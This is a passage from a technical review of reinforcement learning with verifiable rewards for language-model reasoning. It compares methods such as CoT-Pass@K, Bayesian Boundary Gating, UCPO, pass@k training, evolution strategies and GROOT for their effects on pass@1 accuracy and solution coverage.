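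Wu and colleagues also give figures for the models whose token entropy rose while their answers became more alike. Over 32 responses per problem, ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32B model trained with DAPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models became more accurate, and a model that usually gives the right answer has low answer entropy, so the fall in answer entropy isn't in itself a loss.

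### When a right answer is a guess

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers inflate the starting model's score at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning path, are correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts reach the right answer, but only one does so by valid reasoning. Pass@100 is then 65%, and CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

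Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each solution several times. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was held after the starting model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions. The effect was much weaker on MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

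Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions to AIME problems that a 7B starting model solved in under 5% of attempts, excluding problems that were easy to guess. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. This supports their position, but the check covered only six problems and used a different model.

The judge is the weakest part of the case for CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, but they acknowledge that the trained model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. A gap at K = 1,024 also shows only that valid solutions were rare in the starting model, not that they were absent.

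Code is a better test, because a program is unlikely to pass every unit test by luck. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model at large K. Yue and colleagues had tested other coding models on the same benchmark and found that the starting models caught up. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, and guessing can't fully explain why the curves cross.

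Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning paths are sound, and that sound paths reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound paths an average advantage of 1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so it reinforces sound reasoning without checking it. This works only if the model already samples some sound paths. It also leaves some unsound reasoning uncorrected, because GRPO has no training signal once every answer in a group is correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most training problems correctly almost every time, but typically only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning.

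### Problems with no success in 256 attempts

The most direct way to look for new abilities is to track the problems the starting model never solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* does this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 20 passes over the MATH training set. On 976 problems from other benchmarks, the starting model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. After two passes, the model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

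Many of the gains could be luck, since 43 of the 70 early ones depended on a single correct attempt. If training had not changed a problem's success rate, a single success would be as likely to fall in the later batch of 256 attempts as in the earlier one. Five successes would all fall in the later batch only 3% of the time, but just three of the 70 problems had that many. The evidence for real losses is stronger, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

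An untrained model can also appear to gain problems when it gets a second batch of attempts. In the test by Labiad and colleagues, it gained 19.5% this way, compared with 26% here after two passes and 14% after 20. A second batch from the untrained Qwen model would show how many of the gains depended on training. Some probably did, since 11 problems reached five or more successes in at least one of the six checkpoints tested.

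The timing of gains and losses is consistent with the other evidence. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5B model on OlympiadBench during DAPO training. At step 30 it had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and at step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Training only on unsolved problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the losses to updates on problems that the model can already solve. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it continues to sharpen the policy. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last 15 of the 20 training passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

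To test the explanation, the researchers trained separate models on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current group of eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group with no correct answers. The experiment instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. This shifts probability to other answers, including some correct ones. It should also spread the policy out, and Jin and colleagues did find much higher entropy when they trained without positive advantages. The gain in coverage may therefore come mostly from sharpening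 the policy less.

Many of these problems were already solvable with more rollouts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each rollout will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 rollouts.

The study turns the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives each problem a weight according to how much further training on it could raise pass@k. For a problem with success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Since p is unknown, BBG averages this rate over the values that p might have after m successes in n rollouts, assuming that all values were equally likely beforehand:

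u(m) = E[k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹], with p ~ Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1)

The main experiments used n = 8 and k = 16, so a problem with no successes has a weight of 16 × 9/24 = 6. The weight drops to 2.09 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. BBG leaves problems with four or more successes out of the update because their weights fall below a threshold.

The table compares BBG with the same underlying algorithm without the weights, a form of REINFORCE that reduces the reward for correct rollouts to 0.3. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256:

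| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Without BBG, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Without BBG, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and avoided the loss in pass@256. It clearly exceeded the starting model's coverage only on AIME, where the difference is three problems out of 30 in a single run. These results are therefore better evidence that the losses are avoidable than that BBG makes new problems solvable. Stopping after five passes recovered a good part of the lost coverage, though it gave up somewhat more pass@1 than BBG did. BBG also requires extra sampling, because it must generate rollouts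 for a problem before it can decide to leave it out.

### How better steps open longer problems

A model can learn to solve a problem without ever sampling a solution to it during training. A long solution fails if any of its steps fails. If the steps are independent, the success rate is the product of the step accuracies, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the multiplicative barrier.

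With ten steps and an accuracy of 0.4 per step, the success rate is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and pass@256 is only 2.65%. If training raises the step accuracy to 0.7, the success rate becomes 269 times as high, at 2.8%, and pass@256 reaches 99.9%. The effect is even more dramatic for longer solutions:

| Steps in the solution | Pass@256 at step accuracy 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
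| 10 | 2.65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 18.5% | over 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using four algebraic systems in unfamiliar notation to make memorised answers unlikely. In one system, the model adds triples of letters position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained the models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

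Of the test problems that a starting model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the problems that reached it averaged about 60%. A jump from 0 to at least 16 successes in 128 attempts is far too large to be luck. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. But training made some individual operations less reliable, especially ones the Llama and Gemma models already did well.

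This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve in practice. It isn't evidence of new strategies, because training taught the operations directly and the test problems only chained them together. The method also depends on having problems short enough to solve. If the training set contained only ten-step problems and the model got each step right with probability 0.4, about one in 1,200 groups of eight rollouts would include a success. Some methods use a teacher model to supply easier problems.

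The ten-step example also shows why the dispute is partly about what it means for a model to lack an ability. Yue and colleagues would say that a starting model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts already has the solution in its distribution. Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, which in their experiment means 128 attempts. The same model would almost always fail all 128, and they would then say that training created the ability.

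### Frontier systems

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted a few hundred steps or fewer. Frontier systems are far more capable, and by late 2026 they had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

These systems can't have copied the solutions from their training data, because nobody had solved the problems before. But public information doesn't show how much of their success came from RLVR rather than from larger pretrained models, better data, tools or long searches with many attempts. The multiplicative barrier suggests that RLVR could have contributed a lot. In an argument of 100 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% would raise the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. Measuring RLVR's contribution would require running the same system without its RLVR stage on the same problems,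 with the same tools and number of attempts.

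## Rewards that favour rare or varied correct solutions

In ordinary RLVR, the verifier gives every correct rollout the same reward, which provides no incentive to preserve a rare solution when a common one already works. Entropy methods keep the model's token choices uncertain, whether or not that uncertainty leads to correct answers. A more direct remedy is to change how much credit each correct rollout gets.

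Suppose three of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group are correct, one using each of strategies A, B and C from the running example, which have probabilities of 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01. (A real group of eight would rarely contain all three.) GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77.

### Extra reward for unlikely solutions

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, reduce the reward for correct rollouts that the model already finds probable. They rank the G rollouts in a group from most to least probable, starting at 0, and set the reward to

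r = R · (1 − β · (G − rank) / G)

With the paper's setting of β = 0.25, a correct rollout gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group and almost 1 if it is the least probable. Wrong rollouts still get 0. If A, B and C rank first, third and sixth in the group of eight, ordered from most to least probable, their advantages become 1.10, 1.26 and 1.49.

On easy problems, the formula can make a correct rollout's advantage negative. If 31 of 32 rollouts are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the most probable correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.54, so training makes that solution less likely.

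Making rare correct solutions more likely mainly improves coverage. If training multiplies a success rate of 1/512 by 1.2, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, but pass@1 barely moves. The same multiplication raises a success rate of 1/2 by ten points at pass@1 and leaves pass@512 at 100%. When He and colleagues compared the probabilities of sampled correct proofs before and after GRPO, they found that training almost never made the least likely proofs more likely. They suspect the optimizer is responsible. Shared parameters are another plausible cause, since a proof that resembles many other correct proofs also becomes more likely when the model is updated on them.

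Their experiments used theorem proving in Lean, where a lucky guess can't pass the checker. The model attempted each of 9,600 training theorems 32 times, in a single pass over the set:

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three runs also had a KL penalty five times as strong as the GRPO run's. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped coverage from falling but didn't raise it much above the starting model's, so the reward itself seems to help. It slightly lowered accuracy at pass@1 and pass@2.

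According to He and colleagues, a second update per batch helps because clipping stops raising the probability of likely proofs first, while unlikely proofs can still gain. The second update also makes each training step about 37% longer. Jin and colleagues found the opposite effect in mathematics, where four updates per batch gave lower coverage than one. The stronger KL penalty may explain part of the difference, but the two set-ups differ too much to be sure.

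### Rewarding the best attempt in a group

Pass@k training rewards a set of k rollouts if at least one is correct. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) derives each rollout's advantage by averaging over every possible set of k from N rollouts. The average reward across these sets, m, is the standard estimate of pass@k from N rollouts, and each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). The advantages of the wrong rollouts add up to a negative total of the same size as the correct rollouts' total.

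Pass@k training doesn't favour rare solutions to a problem. It multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by one factor, which depends only on how many rollouts are correct. In the example with three correct rollouts out of eight, k = 4 therefore gives A, B and C the same advantage, 0.28. With N = 8 and k = 4, the factor is 0.38 for one correct rollout, 0.30 for two, 0.21 for three and 0.12 for four. It is zero for five or more, because every set of four rollouts then contains a correct one.

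The method can still protect strategy C because it nearly stops training on a problem once about half the attempts succeed. In the earlier drift calculation for GRPO, C lost most of its probability after that point. But training so little on these problems also limits single-attempt accuracy.

On a set of logic and arithmetic puzzles, pass@k training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 17.9% at pass@1 and 29.8% at pass@k, compared with 12.9% and 21.3% for ordinary training. With the 32B model, it scored 0.7 points lower than ordinary training at pass@1 and 1.4 points higher at pass@k. But Lochab and colleagues found losses of five to seven points at pass@1 on mathematics. Slower learning may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues note that a larger k shrinks the advantage values, and they recommend a higher learning rate to compensate. Lochab and colleagues list only one learning rate for each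 model, so they may not have made this adjustment.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. On a single problem with success rate p, pass@k training only rescales the pass@1 gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, the factor BBG also uses, so the two objectives never conflict. They can conflict across many problems, because an update that helps a hard problem may harm an easy one. At k = 8, a problem with a 5% success rate has a weight of 5.6, and one with an 80% success rate has a weight of 0.0001. Suppose an update raises the first success rate to 8% and lowers the second to 70%. Average pass@8 rises from 67% to 74%, while average pass@1 falls from 42.5% to 39%.

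### A uniform target over correct responses

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, does favour rare solutions to the same problem. Let Z be the total probability of a correct response, q(y) = π(y)/Z the share of each correct response, and u the uniform distribution over correct responses. UCPO maximises

L = log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises an uneven split among strategies. The argument for an even split is that it makes the model more robust. If the most common of three strategies stopped working, a model with an 80/15/5 split would keep 20% of its successes, while one with an even split would keep 67%.

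The gradient of log Z is Σ q(y) ∇log π(y), summed over correct responses. Since log q = log π − log Z, the penalty adds τ Σ u(y) ∇log π(y) and subtracts τ ∇log Z. The total is

∇L = Σ [(1 − τ) q(y) + τ u(y)] ∇log π(y)

The n correct rollouts in a group are samples from q. To estimate the part that involves u, UCPO weights each one by the inverse of its probability, which cancels the advantage that common responses have in sampling. The weight on rollout i is therefore

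wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/πⱼ)

These weights sum to one. UCPO multiplies each correct rollout's GRPO advantage by n · wᵢ, so it redistributes credit without changing the total. With the default τ = 0.2, the example works out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability πᵢ | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1/πᵢ | 6.25 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Share of the sum of 1/πⱼ | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| UCPO weight wᵢ | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.410 |
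| Advantage with UCPO | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Advantage with the unlikeliness reward | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Advantage with GRPO | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The even split is the unique optimum of L for any positive τ, but training can first move away from it. If every strategy has its own logit, the gradient of L changes the log-ratio of A to B in proportion to (1 − τ − Z)(q_A − q_B). With τ = 0.2, A keeps pulling ahead until the success rate passes 80%, and then the split evens out. The version for language models rescales GRPO's advantages, so it slows the growth of A's lead by at most a fifth and never reverses it, and a group with only correct rollouts still contributes nothing.

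Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1 / pass@64:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.05 / 68.37 | 41.75 / 74.81 | 47.38 / 79.69 |
| Entropy bonus | 31.36 / 69.01 | 41.61 / 74.97 | 48.00 / 81.74 |
| KL-Cov | 31.61 / 70.30 | 41.14 / 73.98 | 48.77 / 81.73 |
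| Entropy-shaped advantage | 32.08 / 72.40 | 40.11 / 75.54 | 46.38 / 83.12 |
| F-GRPO | 31.80 / 71.60 | 39.08 / 77.36 | 46.66 / 81.18 |
| Pass@k training | 28.79 / 71.13 | 35.07 / 77.86 | 42.66 / 79.92 |
| UCPO | 33.94 / 73.19 | 39.71 / 78.27 | 47.62 / 83.30 |

UCPO has the highest pass@64 for all three models, though it leads the entropy-shaped advantage by less than one point on both 7B models. It barely lowers single-attempt accuracy on the 7B models, but lowers it by about two points on the distilled 1.5B model.

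A few competition problems account for much of the gain. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME sets, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest improvement that Lochab and colleagues highlight, from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024 with the distilled 7B model, amounts to three problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, UCPO's average pass@64 exceeds GRPO's by 4.8 points, and six AIME problems account for 4.0 of those points. OlympiadBench is much larger, and UCPO gained 2.5 points there, or about 17 problems. All three models improved on average, which makes pure luck less likely, but repeated training runs would be better evidence.

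UCPO's coverage also depends on τ. In a sweep on the distilled 1.5B model, coverage was highest at 0.2 and fell below GRPO's at 0.5. A large τ gives a lot of weight to a few improbable rollouts, which makes the updates noisy. Choosing τ on the same benchmarks may also slightly inflate that model's result. UCPO adds almost nothing to the time per training step, because it reuses rollouts and probabilities that GRPO already computes.

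### Distinct texts and distinct strategies

Lochab and colleagues treat each response y in their theory as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy. However, they calculate the weights from the probability of each complete text, so giving distinct texts equal weight doesn't guarantee that distinct strategies get equal weight.

Suppose the model can word strategy A in 1,600 ways and strategy C in 100, and each wording has a probability of 0.0001. UCPO gives all these texts the same weight, even though A is 16 times as common as C. If C had the same total probability but only ten wordings, each would have a probability of 0.001, and UCPO would give C's rollouts less weight than A's.

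Length causes a bigger distortion. At an average of 0.3 nats per token, an extra 100 tokens make a text e³⁰ times less probable. As written, the formula would give nearly all of the inverse-probability share to the least probable correct rollout, which is often just the longest. With three correct rollouts and τ = 0.2, the multipliers n · wᵢ would be close to 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, whatever strategies the rollouts used. The unlikeliness reward avoids such extreme weights because it uses ranks, but it also ranks whole texts, so length can still affect it.

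There is some evidence that UCPO produces solutions that differ in more than wording. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of formulas in a correct rollout that appear in no other correct rollout for the same problem. The average was 0.215 for UCPO, 0.187 for pass@k training, 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 for the entropy bonus. A new formula can come from a new strategy, but it can also come from an extra line of algebra or different variable names. To give strategies equal weight, a method would have to group rollouts by strategy and then divide each group's credit among its members.

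### Matching a distribution instead of maximising reward

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. If the target is an even split between three solutions and the policy has a 98/1/1 split, the reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ target), is 0.99 and the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ policy), is 1.98. If the third solution's probability then drops from 1% to 0.01% and the first absorbs the difference, the reverse divergence rises only to 1.04, but the forward divergence rises to 3.51. Forward KL therefore penalises the loss of a rare solution much more heavily. UCPO's penalty is also a forward KL.

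The direction of the divergence can't fully explain why solutions are lost under 0/1 rewards. Exact minimisation in either direction would preserve every solution, because both divergences reach zero only when the policy equals the target. Plain reward maximisation has no such target distribution over correct responses.

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) gives each rollout in a group a target probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 1, if three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has a target probability of 0.207 and each wrong one 0.076. DMPO also computes a second distribution over the group, proportional to exp(φ), where φ is a rollout's average log-probability per token. It adds the mean squared difference between the two distributions to the GRPO loss.

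Averaging per token avoids the length problem but makes the method almost insensitive to rarity. If one 500-token rollout is 16 times as probable as another, their values of φ differ by only 0.0055, so DMPO treats them as already nearly equal. With 0/1 rewards, the extra term should mostly raise the probability of correct rollouts and lower that of wrong ones, much as GRPO does.

The results fit this reading. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy to 44.5%, against 42.5% for GRPO, but Li and colleagues don't report pass@k for these tests. Their main experiments used hard optimisation problems on graphs, where a better solution earns a higher reward. With invalid solutions counted as zero, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference solver's, against 40.1% for GRPO. This is evidence that DMPO helps the model find better solutions, but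 it doesn't show that the model kept several equally good ones. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's.

### Perturbing weights instead of following gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) change the search itself rather than the reward. Each step adds random noise to all of a model's weights to make N slightly different copies, and each copy answers the same batch of problems. If copy i has noise εᵢ and a standardised average reward of zᵢ, the weights θ become

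θ + (α/N) · Σᵢ zᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the step size. The model moves towards perturbations that scored above average, without computing a gradient through any response.

Two studies from August 2026 found that ES keeps broader coverage than GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, used 32 perturbed copies per step for ES and eight rollouts per problem for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including science questions and code. They also trained a distilled 1.5B model on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1 / pass@32:

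| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

ES scored 0.9 to 3.4 points higher than GRPO at pass@32 but 1.2 to 3.0 points lower at pass@1. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ES scored slightly below the starting model at pass@1. The comparison on the distilled model is less controlled because its GRPO result comes from a previously released checkpoint.

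*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at k = 2 and outperformed it at larger k. In the Qwen2.5 tests on GSM8K, the starting models eventually overtook reinforcement learning, but they didn't overtake ES at any k up to 128. The comparisons at 14B and 32B again used released checkpoints.

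Why ES preserves coverage is less clear. Ba and colleagues prove that one attempt from each of several different models is at least as likely to include a success as the same number of attempts from one model with the same average success rate. For example, one attempt each from models with success rates of 10% and 50% solves a problem 55% of the time, compared with 51% for two attempts from a model with a 30% success rate. But training ends with a single model, which keeps this benefit only under further conditions. Decoding may also matter. In the GSM8K runs, ES scored greedy responses, so making a token more probable once it was already the model's first choice would have done little to improve the score.

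ES may also preserve coverage partly because it learns less. It gained less than GRPO at pass@1 in every comparison by Ba and colleagues, and earlier experiments showed that stopping GRPO early also preserves coverage. Comparing ES with a GRPO run stopped at the same pass@1 would separate the two explanations.

ES generates four times as many responses as GRPO, but Ba and colleagues estimate that each response takes about a quarter of the computation, so the two methods use equal computation overall. ES saves the memory that backpropagation uses, but generating responses is often the slow part, and ES has to generate more of them. ES also moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. Most of that movement seems to be harmless noise, since undoing the smallest changes left accuracy broadly stable. Average pass@32 on tasks outside the training data stayed about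 the same or improved for the three GSM8K models, though individual tasks sometimes got worse.

### When broader coverage is worth lower accuracy

These methods mainly preserve solutions that training still samples. Reweighting can't help strategy C in the many groups of eight rollouts that don't include it. If a rare solution is the only correct rollout in its group, UCPO gives it a weight of one and standardising the rewards cancels the unlikeliness adjustment, so both methods make the same update as GRPO. They can preserve a second or third solution to a problem that the model already solves, but they add almost nothing on a frontier problem. ES has a similar limit, because a problem that every perturbed copy fails doesn't affect which copies score above average.

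Lower single-attempt accuracy is acceptable when the user can make many attempts and has a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer. Formal proof is the clearest case. With the distilled 1.5B model, UCPO would lower accuracy by two points for someone who makes one attempt, but raise it by 3.5 points for someone with 64 attempts and a perfect checker. A weaker checker can eliminate that gain. If it accepts 1% of wrong programs, it has a 47% chance of accepting at least one of 64 wrong attempts. Barakat and colleagues add that many deployed systems have tight limits on time or cost, or need a reliable first answer when no checker is available.

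Even then, a loss is worth accepting only if no other method avoids it. In the comparison by Lochab and colleagues, pass@k training scored lower than UCPO on both measures for all three models.

A temporary loss can also lead to higher scores later in training. Chen and colleagues followed pass@k training with ordinary training on the same puzzles. The 7B model reached 30.8% at pass@1, compared with 12.9% after ordinary training alone. Much of the gain came from cipher puzzles, where its score rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second stage. The gain was smaller for the 32B model, which reached 45.2% with ordinary training alone and 46.8% with both stages.

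## Sampling different strategies on purpose

Changing the rewards can't help with a strategy that never appears in the samples. Another option is to change how the model samples, so that a set of attempts covers several strategies instead of several versions of one.

### Why independent samples repeat a favourite strategy

Independent attempts at a problem all come from the same distribution, so they often repeat the same strategy. With the 80/15/5 split between strategies A, B and C, four correct solutions contain an average of 1.7 different strategies, and eight contain only 2.1. A model that followed an instruction to use a different strategy each time would cover all three in three attempts.

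Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, checked for repetition in OpenThoughts3, a public dataset with 16 long solutions to each mathematics problem. They had a language model compare summaries of the solutions to 1,600 problems. For 58% of the problems, it judged that all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

Raising the temperature is a clumsy way to fix this because it affects every token, not only those that determine the strategy. Suppose a single token decides between A, B and C. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases C's share from 5% to 11%. But where one token is right with probability 0.99 and 100 irrelevant tokens share the rest equally, it also raises the chance of an irrelevant token from 1% to 18%. The strategy also rarely depends on one token, so a solution that starts with different words can easily return to the usual approach.

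Gurung and colleagues measured this trade-off with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,833 hard programming problems. With four independent attempts at each, the model solved 42 problems at a temperature of 0.85 and 64 at 1.5, but only 34 at 2.5, as program quality fell. Higher temperatures had also led to faulty reasoning in the STaR experiments, and B-STaR's schedule raised the temperature only as the model improved.

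### Choosing varied solutions from a larger pool

The simplest remedy is to sample more solutions than training needs and keep a varied subset. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) did this for iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Their method pools the samples from all rounds so far and removes outliers, meaning solutions with unusual sentence embeddings. It then starts with one random solution and repeatedly adds the remaining one that makes the set most diverse. They added the filter because selecting for diversity alone lowered accuracy in early tests, probably by favouring bad solutions.

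With Mistral-7B and 50 samples per problem, DIVE made the text more varied. On GSM8K, the score for distinct word sequences among correct solutions rose from 0.309 to 0.448, and the embedding-based score rose from 0.106 to 0.152. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.2%. On MATH, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 19.4%, but the share of problems solved within 50 attempts fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems, possibly because both scores measure how the text differs and do not identify strategies.

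Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), the measure that Ju and colleagues propose, tries to get closer to strategy by comparing solutions step by step:

1. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, leaving out the particular numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each step into a vector.
3. For each step in the shorter summary, RPD finds the closest step in the longer one. The score is the average of these distances.

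If the closest matches for three steps are at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.3. A more detailed version of the same solution still gets a low score, because each step of the shorter summary has a close match. Reordering the steps doesn't change the score. But the average can hide a single decisive difference, like the third step in this example.

To test RPD, Ju and colleagues compared it with other methods at picking the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems. A separate language model judged that the pair used different strategies for 53 problems with RPD, 48 with embeddings of the summaries, 40 with embeddings of the full solutions and 27 with random choice. The first two numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that all the solutions to 58% of problems share one strategy, since only about 42 problems in 100 should then contain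 a differing pair. The two judges must have used different standards for what counts as a strategy.

Ju and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on different sets of 300 solutions. Training on three RPD-selected solutions to each of 100 problems raised average pass@16 by 2.8 points over training on one random solution to each of 300 problems, with similar pass@1. On the hardest MATH problems, pass@16 was 79.3% with RPD, 77.4% with one solution per problem, and 77.2% with three random solutions, so more solutions per problem didn't help unless they were varied. Most of the gain seems to depend on choosing problems that have varied solutions. RPD-selected problems with random solutions scored 78.4%, while random problems with RPD-selected solutions scored 77.4%. However, there are only 134 problems in this test, so each of these differences on the hardest problems amounts to fewer than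 three problems.

### Planning the approaches before solving

Selection can't add a strategy that is missing from the pool. Gurung and colleagues instead have the model write down several approaches and then solve the problem with each one. They compare two ways of planning:

- **Verbalized Sampling (VS):** The model lists four approaches and estimates the probability of each.
- **GROOT:** The model draws up a decision tree and picks four paths through it. For finding the k-th smallest number in a list, the main branches might be sorting the list, keeping a heap of the smallest numbers seen so far, or repeatedly partitioning the list. Lower branches cover choices within each approach.

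Any two GROOT paths differ in at least one decision that the model identified as important, but the approaches in a VS list aren't guaranteed to differ.

The rest of the process is the same for both. The researchers put each approach into a separate prompt with the original problem and instruct the model to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discard responses that mention the instruction, and usually also programs that fail the tests. They fine-tune the model on the original problem and the remaining responses, without the instruction. At test time, the model gets only the problem, so any change in its behaviour must come from training.

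Different plans don't guarantee different programs. One task was to count the trains that run entirely within given sections of a railway. One GROOT plan was to check every train for every section, although the model had also written that this would be too slow. The resulting program used an efficient sorted sweep instead, and it was correct. The four probabilities in the VS list for this problem added up to 1.4, so they were unreliable.

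### Results on frontier code problems

All 1,833 training problems in this experiment were frontier problems, meaning that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved each one at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts at each, GROOT solved 155 of them at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 42.

At a temperature of 1.5, four independent samples per problem solved 60 problems, and 64 samples solved 379. On a smooth curve through those two results, matching GROOT's 155 solved problems would take about 17 samples per problem, roughly four times as many as GROOT used. Gurung and colleagues estimate about 26 because they assume that the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of samples, but growth slows as samples accumulate.

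The next table gives average scores on frontier problems from two benchmarks that the researchers did not use for training, LiveCodeBench and OJBench:

| Training data, per problem | Correct examples | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 independent samples | 44 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 64 independent samples | 749 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
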